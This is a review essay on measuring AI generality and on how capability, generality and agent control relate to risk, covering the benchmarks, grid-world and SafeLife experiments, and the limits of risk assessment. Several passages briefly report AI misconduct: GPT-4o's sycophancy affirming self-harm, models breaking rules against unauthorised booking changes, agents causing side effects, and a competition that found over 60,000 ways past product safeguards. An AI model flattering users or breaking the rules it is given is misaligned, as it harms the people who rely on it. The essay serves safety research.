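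A more basic concern is that a framework based on human abilities may not suit machines. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues this after testing nine models on tasks based on the same theory. It converts their raw scores into IQs with the usual formula, 100 + 15(X − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of human scores. The conversion makes sense only if a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Zhou and colleagues think that working memory and processing speed in particular are not very informative about AI systems. The two make up a fifth of the AGI score.

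The human standard is also vague. The sample questions range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of the last two. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not describing an aggregate of everything educated people know, but it is hard to tell how close a score of 100% comes to such an aggregate without testing people on the same tasks.

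### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Testing people and AI systems on the same tasks is central to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind. Its taxonomy has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once.

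The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks that isolate each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, stay private so that no model can train on them, and go through an independent audit. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, estimate the uncertainty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

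Burnell and colleagues do not combine the profile into one number. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Far fewer than half of the people in the sample would be above the median on all ten, because someone with an above-average memory may have below-average social skills.

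No system has a full profile yet. The published examples are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also treat a system's propensities, such as its tendency to take risks, as separate from its abilities, so even a perfect profile would not show whether the system is safe.

Tools make breadth harder to measure. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the model alone would not behave like the product. But when a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools.

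### Measuring what tasks demand

Zhou and colleagues rate each question on their 18 scales, a method they call ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A question about someone who looks for a marble in the wrong place because they don't know it has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

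A model's profile is in the same units as a task's, so a tester can compare the two directly. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's levels add up to 9 and the task's demands to only 5, but the model will probably fail because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

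Some questions are hard for reasons that have little to do with the ability they are meant to test. Getting ten easy sums correct is harder than getting one correct, but it requires no more advanced arithmetic. Two of the 18 scales account for this by rating how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, also used it to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to test with those they actually test. The overlap was highest, at 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. Nine benchmarks had no overlap, including one named "Reasoning". A tester who chooses one benchmark per domain by its label could easily end up with a profile of the wrong abilities.

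Among the 15 models in the original study, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better at logic, learning and understanding other minds. A company can therefore improve one group of abilities without doing much for another.

According to the ADeLe Team, the initial choice of abilities matters less than one might expect, as long as researchers check whether the resulting profiles predict success on new tasks. This is a good test, but neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues have applied it to their own lists yet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published AI capability scales in 2025, but experts assign the levels instead of deriving them from experiments. ADeLe is limited too, because its first version covers only text and most of the benchmarks it draws on contain hardly any questions that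 test spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

All of these measures test what a system can do at the time of the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone does not measure intelligence, because a developer can produce it for almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned to do so, and we can infer that they could learn other difficult things. We cannot infer this about a chess program, because its skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account the scope of the tasks, how far they differ from what the system has encountered, and the knowledge and experience it started with.

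*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) concludes that the DeepMind levels, the ten-domain score and Chollet's definition measure three different quantities. Aguilera Briones illustrates this with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions. These verdicts are less secure than the general point because one person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

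Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people solve without special knowledge. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version. Models at first did far worse on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were far higher. The AGI Society adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human, which matters because the test measures efficiency.

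Wu (吴, 2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") that ARC Prize, which runs the tests, called the result important progress towards generality but did not claim that Astra was AGI. That caution seems right, because the puzzles test one kind of novelty, and a system that learns their rules quickly may still be slow to learn a new job.

Measures of current skill and of learning speed are both useful for safety. A skill can do as much damage whether the system learned it from vast amounts of data or in an afternoon. But a list of a fast learner's current skills will soon be out of date.

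### Combining the domains

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, which lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. The alternative uses the power mean of the n domain scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

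The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p = −1. Lowering p gives the weakest domains more influence. Only the lowest score counts in the limit as p approaches minus infinity, and only the highest counts as p approaches plus infinity.

The table compares a system that scores 81% in all ten domains with one that scores 90% in nine and 0% in the tenth.

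| Rule | 81% in all ten | 90% in nine, 0% in one |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 81% | 90% |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 81% | 81% |
| p = 0.5 | 81% | 73% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 81% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 81% | 0% |

Fourati's coherence-based score is the average of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1. It gives the even system 81% and the uneven one about a third. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a mean of 57%).

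The argument for penalising gaps is that abilities depend on each other. In people, a poor working memory limits reasoning, and complex machines often perform only as well as their weakest part. GPT-5 does not fit this argument well, since it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for long-term memory storage. Researchers need to test each system to find out whether a gap in one domain holds back the others, because a formula cannot settle this in advance.

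Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to its 24% than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak support, because the percentages come from different scales and there is no particular reason for them to agree.

The score is also very sensitive to zeros. GPT-5 has one, so its geometric mean should be 0%, but Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny constant, which raises the figure to 16%. A constant a thousand times smaller would halve that figure. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that improves only at long-term memory storage, from 0% to 30%. Its arithmetic mean rises by three points, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

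The choice of boundaries between domains can matter just as much. McGrew lists the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged GPT-5's scores of 0% and 40%, the model would have had nine domains and no zeros. Its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%, with no change in what the model could do.

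### Gaps, peaks and danger

Penalising gaps makes sense in a test that certifies AGI, since a system with a serious gap is not AGI on most definitions, but it can be misleading in a test for danger. If the uneven system's missing domain is hearing, its geometric mean is 0%, but it may be better at finding security holes in software than the system that scores 81% at everything. A test for harms that require only one strong ability should focus on the highest scores, which would rank the uneven system first.

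Other harms require several abilities together. To run a long fraud, a system has to plan, write convincingly and remember what it has told each victim, and the weakest of these abilities may limit the whole scheme. For each serious harm, an assessor should therefore identify the abilities it requires and measure how good the system is at the weakest of them. The system's other abilities are irrelevant to that harm, however poor they are, but an average over all ten domains mixes them with the required ones.

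Even a gap in a necessary ability is only partly reassuring, because tools or people may make up for it. A model that cannot store new memories can keep notes in a file, and one that cannot see can ask a person to describe a picture. On ARC-AGI-3, software that preserved Astra's reasoning raised the model's score by 37 points. An assessment of a model on its own may therefore miss a danger that appears as soon as a customer connects the model to ordinary tools.

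### Breadth over paid work

Tests of real work avoid some of these problems by not dividing ability into domains. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026.

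Astra has mixed results on other tests of work. Wu reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. Wu thinks the model does best when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague.

The index measures breadth over only one part of the economy, freelance projects that start with a description and end with a file, which excludes work like nursing or management. A single percentage also doesn't show whether an agent's successes are spread over every kind of project or concentrated in one. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition, and Burnell and colleagues regard tests on real work as a complement to cognitive tests. Tests on real projects are better for predicting economic effects,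 while tests of separate abilities can help explain why a system failed.

### Generality relative to a choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no measure can avoid such choices. In Majumdar's formal treatment, nobody can say that an agent is general without specifying a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how to score performance, and what resources the agent may use. The simplest measure of generality is then the agent's expected score:

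G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here τ is a task drawn from the chosen distribution, A is the agent, B is its budget of time, computing power, memory, data and tools, and Π is the agent's performance. Changing the distribution changes G, even if the agent stays the same.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, if the change moves some weight onto tasks where performance collapses. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the expected score by at most 0.01. A system that barely passed the threshold for AGI might then fail, but its measured breadth would hardly change. The result is more serious if a small change means altering every task slightly, for example by rewording it, because an agent that depends on familiar wording could then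 fail nearly every task.

This relativity applies to people too. They do well at tasks their surroundings and culture have prepared them for, and badly at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. Calling a system "human-level" therefore does not specify which tasks it must do. The measures above also differ in whom they compare systems with: skilled workers, well-educated adults or people who finished secondary school.

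## A model linking generality, capability and control to risk

None of these measures shows whether breadth makes a system more dangerous. Burden and Hernandez Orallo addressed that question in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, a position paper for a workshop in New York in February 2020. They argued that warnings about a machine's "level" of intelligence conflate capability, generality and control, which may affect risk in different ways. The paper takes its measures of capability and generality from the agent characteristic curve.

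"Control" has three meanings in the paper. In the formal model it means agent control, or how regular and deliberate an agent's own behaviour is. Elsewhere it means an agent's power over its surroundings, or the methods people use to keep a system in check, which determine its controllability. A toy train that runs round its track all day has a great deal of agent control but hardly any power over its surroundings, and if it has no off switch, it isn't very controllable.

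### How each factor might affect risk

Weak systems are dangerous because they fail at their jobs. Burden and Hernandez Orallo call these dangers "known unknowns". The owner of a poor smoke alarm knows that it will miss some fires, but not which ones. As a system becomes more capable, people find it harder to foresee which situations it will pass through and what side effects will follow, so the dangers become "unknown unknowns".

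Generality could raise or lower risk. Safety guarantees take more work for a system that is good at a wide range of tasks. If its capability stays the same, a more general system also fails more often on hard tasks, because it succeeds on more of the easy tasks and fewer of the hard ones, and the hard tasks may be more dangerous. But a general system is more predictable at any given difficulty, so people can worry less about an automated assistant that handles every easy request. Burden and Hernandez Orallo do not say which effect is larger. Their point about hard tasks also depends on the task, since failing to land a damaged aircraft is disastrous, but failing to design a nerve agent is safer than succeeding.

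"Generality and the Safety of Artificial General Intelligence" predicts that agent control will lower risk, because an assistant that sometimes acts at random may fail even at easy tasks. This holds only if the agent's goals agree with people's safety standards, since an agent can pursue a bad goal very consistently. The paper also warns about excessive control in a different sense, power over the surroundings, which can leave other agents with less freedom. Researchers have tried to limit such power by penalising actions that cannot be undone.

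The factors may also strengthen each other. An agent with more power over its surroundings can take new actions, which can make it more capable or more general. A capable, general agent may find weaknesses in its surroundings and gain power by exploiting them. The paper shows these links as arrows in a diagram but does not estimate their strength.

### Predicting agents more capable than their observers

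The claim about unforeseen dangers relies on an idea named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains the idea using Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by copying them, so its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) uses a similar argument to show that a person cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence.

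The argument leaves open whether people can predict most of the decisions, or the outcome. *Vingean uncertainty* imagines a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random with the probability that an observer would give to Deep Blue making it. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found a good move, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. As a program gets stronger, observers therefore become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result.

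This is only partly comforting, because observers need to know the agent's goal to predict the result, and the agent may still do harm while pursuing it.

Vinge's idea also reveals a gap in the 2020 paper, which assumes that an agent with more agent control is more predictable. Agent control describes how much the agent's behaviour varies, not how much an observer knows about it. A weaker player cannot predict what a chess program will do in a new position, even if the program always makes the same move in the same position.

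### The grid world

Burden and Hernandez Orallo make their ideas precise in a simple simulated world. An agent moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right on a grid. It succeeds if it reaches a goal cell within a fixed number of steps. Some cells may be pits, and an agent that falls into one stays there for the rest of the episode. Each arrangement of agent, goal and pits is a separate environment, and a probability distribution determines how often each one occurs.

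| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of an environment | 1 minus a random walker's chance of success |
| Capability | Area under the curve of success against difficulty |
| Generality | Steepness of that curve |
| Agent control in one environment | Maximum entropy minus the entropy of the states the agent visits |
| Overall agent control | Average agent control over the environments where the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ |
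| Risk | Chance of falling into a pit, averaged over all environments |

Entropy measures how spread out the visits are. An agent that never leaves its cell has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally among eight cells has an entropy of 3 bits. The tester chooses δ, the highest failure rate that still counts as reliable success.

In the grid world, an agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because it trained on such cases, is specialised. The paper describes an agent that takes the best route to the goal as high in capability, generality and agent control. It describes a random walker as medium in generality, low in capability and very low in agent control. The paper reports no experiments in this world, so these descriptions are predictions from the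 definitions.

### The random walker's score

The paper's definitions do not support its description of the random walker. By construction, the walker succeeds with probability 1 − h in an environment of difficulty h, so its curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0. The area under the curve is 0.5 out of a possible 1, which is a middling capability, although the paper describes it as low. The walker's normalised generality of 0.82 is higher than most of the averages from the 2021 tests.

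The difficulty scale causes this problem. Half of the scale consists of environments that a random walker solves more often than not, while nearly everything that requires skill falls near the top. Suppose the goal is at the end of a straight corridor with pits along both sides. Each random move has an even chance of ending in a pit, so a random walker gets through a 10-step corridor less than once in a thousand attempts, and a 20-step corridor less than once in a million. The two difficulties are almost equal, at above 0.999 and above 0.999999.

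A logarithmic scale would spread these cases out. If difficulty is −log₂ of the random walker's chance of success, the corridors have difficulties of at least 10 and 20. The random walker then has a capability of only about 1.4, which could fairly be called "low" compared with the capability of 20 for an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 20.

The random walker's agent control is also doubtful. With δ at 0.05, the average includes only environments where the walker succeeds at least 95% of the time. There may be very few of these, and if there are none, its agent control is undefined.

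### Whether more agent control means less risk

The paper's only formal claim about risk is that risk falls as an agent's control rises. As control increases, the entropy of the states the agent visits must fall in the environments where it succeeds. The agent is then less likely to leave the successful path, and so less likely to enter a pit.

The trouble is that there was hardly any risk in those environments to begin with. An agent that falls into a pit cannot reach the goal, so wherever it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, its chance of falling is at most δ. This is true whatever its entropy. If q is the share of environments that meet the condition, overall risk is

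Risk = q × (risk where the agent is reliable) + (1 − q) × (risk elsewhere)

When δ is 0.05 and q is one half, the first term is at most 0.025. The rest of the risk comes from environments that the measure of agent control leaves out.

An agent can therefore behave more regularly than another where it succeeds and be more dangerous where it fails. For example, suppose two agents move on a grid of 64 cells, where the maximum entropy is 6 bits. The goal is in the upper half of the grid half the time and in the lower half otherwise. Both agents always succeed when it is in the upper half and always fail when it is in the lower half. The first agent takes many different safe routes to the upper goals and circles in an empty corner when the goal is in the lower half. The second always takes the same route to the upper half, even when the goal is in the lower half and there is a pit in the way.

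| | Wanderer | Marcher |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy where it succeeds | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Overall agent control | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Risk where it succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Risk where it fails | 0 | 1 |
| Overall risk | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging agent control over all environments would not fix the claim, because an agent that walks straight into the nearest pit behaves in a very regular way. Burden and Hernandez Orallo need the condition about success to exclude such agents, but this condition also excludes most of the risk.

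The second step of the argument fails too, because entropy depends on the length of a route as well as on how often the agent strays from it. An agent that always takes the same path through 8 cells has an entropy of 3 bits. An agent that always takes the same 16-cell detour to avoid the pits has an entropy of 4 bits, so the more cautious agent has less agent control.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied this kind of detour in a grid world with a cliff. They trained agents to reach a target and rewarded them for varying their actions. Fewer actions are safe at the cliff's edge, so an agent that must avoid falling can vary its actions less there. With a larger reward for variety, the agents' most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer. Agents that then followed their most likely actions coped better with random disturbances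 to their movements. Variety during training made the agents safer, although the behaviour that Massiani and colleagues recommend after training is regular.

A weaker version of the claim is still true. If an agent is following a safe route past some pits, adding random moves puts it in more danger. But this compares the same agent with and without random moves, so it does not justify ranking different agents' risks by their agent control.

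### What the grid world leaves out

The only harm in the grid world is falling into a pit, which always means failing the task. An agent's overall risk therefore cannot exceed its overall failure rate, and an agent that always succeeds poses no risk. The model cannot represent a system that does harm by succeeding, or one that reaches its goal but breaks something on the way, which are the dangers that make people worry about capable systems.

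It cannot show Vingean uncertainty well either. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play. A person can work out the shortest safe route on a small, fully visible grid by hand, so no agent can be much better at the task than its observers.

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, lists many other characteristics that the grid world holds fixed or omits. Some are internal, such as whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, which gives it time to drift from its design. Others concern its surroundings, such as whether it can alter the source of its own rewards, or whether people rely on it to prevent harm. The survey also distinguishes systems with no model of the world from those that can predict an action's consequences before taking it. A program can score very well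 at a video game without being able to predict which move will kill the player.

The survey also covers how an operator can intervene, which determines controllability. The grid world has no operator, so its agents have no controllability to measure. The survey, in turn, says that it does not fully consider performance, autonomy and generality. It is a useful checklist alongside the 2020 model, but neither work explains how the two sets of characteristics combine.

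### Side effects in SafeLife

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to a richer simulation, SafeLife, in which an agent can succeed and still do damage. SafeLife is a grid of living and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent had to build patterns of living cells in marked places and then reach an exit. Green cells were already growing on the board, and the agent's reward did not penalize it for destroying them.

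SafeLife measures the damage by simulating the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and comparing it with a board on which the agent never existed. The score is 0 if the green cells are undisturbed and 4/7 if the agent destroys four out of seven. Burden and colleagues tested two learning methods, DQN and PPO, after 5, 10 and 30 million steps of training, along with an agent that acted at random. Each agent played 13,000 episodes.

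| Agent | Tasks passed | Average reward | Side effects | Exploration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| DQN, 10 million | 10% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| DQN, 30 million | 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| PPO, 10 million | 68% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| PPO, 30 million | 71% | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Random | 10% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

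More training made DQN far more capable but hardly changed its side effects. DQN after 5 million steps did the least damage of any agent, and it passed fewer tasks than the random agent.

The results for individual episodes are more informative than the averages. PPO's side effects rose as its reward went from 0 to about 0.4 of the maximum, then fell at higher rewards. Burden and colleagues suggest that the worst damage happens when an agent only partly knows what to do. An agent that gets no reward may be stuck in a loop and disturb little, while one that knows the solution goes straight to it. If so, risk does not simply rise or fall with capability.

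The exploration rate is this experiment's closest measure of a lack of agent control, and the experiment did not measure generality. PPO agents did more damage in episodes where they explored more, and the random agent explored the most and did by far the most damage. This pattern fits the idea that regular behaviour is safer, and it covers failed episodes as well as successful ones. But the layout of the board affected both exploration and damage. Boards with many green cells are harder to explore fully, and the highest exploration rates occurred mostly on small boards with nothing to damage.

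If partial competence is the problem, an agent should be more careful when it is unsure. *How Sure to Be Safe?* (Burden, Hernandez-Orallo and Heigeartaigh, 2022) tested this idea in SafeLife and in Vase World, another simulation of side effects, by adding a safety policy that took over whenever the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. With this policy, agents could achieve better combinations of performance and safety than the original agents could.

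### Regularity in language models

Deployed language models provide a different test of the link between agent control and risk. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of office-style and customer service tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. A model's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is its probability of success. This is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

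Larger models generally broke fewer rules, such as the ban on unauthorised changes to a customer's booking, but they were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may be less consistent because they have more ways of solving a task. Companies may also have trained the larger models more carefully to follow rules, so the difference in rule-breaking may not be due to size alone. The results still show that a less consistent model can do less harm, so consistency cannot be used as a measure of safety. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a perfectly consistent agent may be pursuing the wrong goal.

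Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of failure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias (a tendency towards a particular wrong answer) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). When models took more steps of reasoning or action, a larger share of their error came from variance. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

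Agent control can therefore vary with task length, and the same model can be regular on short tasks and erratic on long ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is reasonable for the tasks they tested, where the intended answer was clear. They accept that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, but this is rarely possible when actions cannot be undone, such as when an agent has to walk past a pit.

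### Certifying a safe region

The 2020 paper makes its most useful proposal in its discussion. If an agent is reliable up to some difficulty, has no gaps below it, and behaves regularly there, people can treat everything up to that difficulty as a safe area and keep the agent away from anything harder. A tester can measure the risk inside the safe area directly, so the proposal doesn't depend on the failed argument about agent control.

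Later work dropped the requirement that difficulty mark the boundary. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's "validity envelope" as the largest part of its range of uses where its expected performance is high enough and people can predict that performance accurately enough. Anything known about a task in advance can help set this boundary.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) turned this into a test for language models. The paper compares two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so a person can take over after dark. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but they come at random, so the driver never knows when to step in. The weaker system is safer because people know when not to use it.

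PredictaBoard pairs each language model with an "assessor", a second program that estimates, from the question alone, the model's chance of answering correctly. The tester rejects the questions with the lowest estimates until the error rate on the rest falls to an acceptable level, such as 5%. The score is the share of questions that remain. It rewards both competence and predictability, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but has no questions left. In one illustration, a model with 50% accuracy scores higher than one with 66% because its assessor is much better at spotting the failures.

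This method improves on the 2020 model because it identifies the cases where an agent is likely to fail, so that people can keep the agent away from them. It also works for a system with large gaps, if somebody can predict where they are. But the certificate applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and the error rate counts trivial and disastrous mistakes equally. A model may also cause many side effects in a region where it usually succeeds, as in SafeLife. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testers could use safety scores instead of correct answers, but the first version of PredictaBoard predicts only whether an answer is right.

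## Hazards that cannot all be listed in advance

Before anyone can use PredictaBoard to certify a language model, somebody has to decide what the test should contain. For a general-purpose model, that decision involves guesswork, and a hazard nobody thinks of will be missing from every later step of the assessment.

### How breadth weakens each step

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) works through the stages of an ordinary risk assessment for general-purpose AI. It points out that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems.

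The first step, defining the scope, is often incomplete because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It is also unclear where one company's product ends and another's begins. For example, a hospital that retrains a general model on its own records is the developer's customer but has also produced a new medical system. There is no standard method for dividing responsibility between the hospital and the developer.

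To look for hazards in a chemical plant, engineers often take each part of the process in turn and ask what would happen if the flow stopped, or was higher or lower than the design requires. This works because a plant has a limited number of pipes and a correct flow for each. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of parts, and its developer cannot state a correct output for every request. Records of past accidents are only a partial substitute, because incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attracted the most attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

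*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* compares AI safety with aviation safety. About one flight in 16 million has a fatal accident. The industry took decades to reach that rate, and it could measure its progress by a single outcome, whether the plane landed safely. The essay argues that AGI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. People have long experience of human failings, but an AI system has a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses and works much faster.

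Breadth also makes it harder to reduce a risk that assessors have found. A program that translates instruction manuals can refuse every question about overdoses without becoming less useful to its users. A general model that did the same would be useless to a nurse on a poisons helpline.

### Combinations of skills

Some hazards come from combining skills that are harmless on their own. A model that can search public records, imitate a voice and hold a conversation can phone a man, pretend to be his daughter and ask for money. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that risks often arise when two or more capabilities interact in unexpected ways.

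The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. A system with n skills has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three skills. Ten skills give 120 sets, and forty give 9,880. A team that spent an hour on each set and worked 40 hours a week would need three weeks to test the system with ten skills and nearly five years to test the one with forty.

Most of these sets are harmless, so the figures are a better guide to how much searching is needed than to how much danger there is. Assessors can avoid much of this searching by starting from a harm, as in the earlier example of a long fraud, but they will then find only routes to harms that somebody has already imagined.

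### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a tester wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts in one particular use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

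(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 29,956, so the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing a thousand separate uses would take about 30 million trials. The tester would then have 95% confidence in each result but not in all of them together, because a thousand tests give many chances for a lucky pass. Being 95% confident in the whole set takes almost 100 million trials.

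Testers could run fewer trials by drawing 30,000 at random from all the uses together. If none fails, the overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But a use that accounts for one request in a thousand would come up only about 30 times, and a model with a failure rate of nearly 10% on that use could still pass all 30. The overall failure rate could therefore be very low even if the model gave dangerous answers to one in ten questions about, say, children's medicine doses.

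These totals are based on the assumption that success in one use is no evidence about any other. If the same few weaknesses cause most failures across all uses, far fewer trials are needed.

Engineers in other fields do not rely on trials alone. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide easily into parts that they can analyse this way.

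Random trials also miss failures that occur only when someone provokes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful ability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

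### One model in many sectors

Suppose ten sectors, including banking, medicine and power, each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten sectors fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten use the same model, and the fault lies in the model, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, one sector every ten years, so assessing each sector separately would not reveal the difference. The difference matters because a country can cope with failures in its hospitals much more easily while its banks and power companies are working.

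A small example of a shared failure occurred in April 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's tests missed that its model GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, or too ready to agree with people and flatter them. It affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. No sector stopped working, but the flaw was not limited to one use, because a model that agrees too readily can endorse a bad business plan as easily as a bad medical decision.

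Narrow systems can also fail together, for example if every bank buys the same fraud detector, but the damage starts in one kind of work. A shared model also has an advantage, because a developer that runs it on its own computers can correct a fault for everyone at once.

### Operating limits

Makers of driverless cars also face an open-ended world, and they deal with it partly by restricting where and when their cars drive. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes an operational design domain as the boundaries within which a system has to work properly. For a car, these might be certain roads, kinds of weather and times of day.

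Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed setting such limits for general-purpose models. The developer would describe the application, the people involved, the points where something could go wrong, the groups that a failure might harm most and the assets at stake. Assessors would then look for hazards within that description. In one example, a skin cancer detection program may miss the disease on darker skin because its training data was unrepresentative.

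Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, and that nobody has a standard way to certify "generic" vehicles. On this view, it would be just as odd to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one.

This works well for a product with a definite job, but each intended use requires its own risk assessment, so a developer that sells one model for a thousand uses would need a thousand assessments. The limits also do not make the list of hazards complete, because nobody can enumerate every driving situation, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*.

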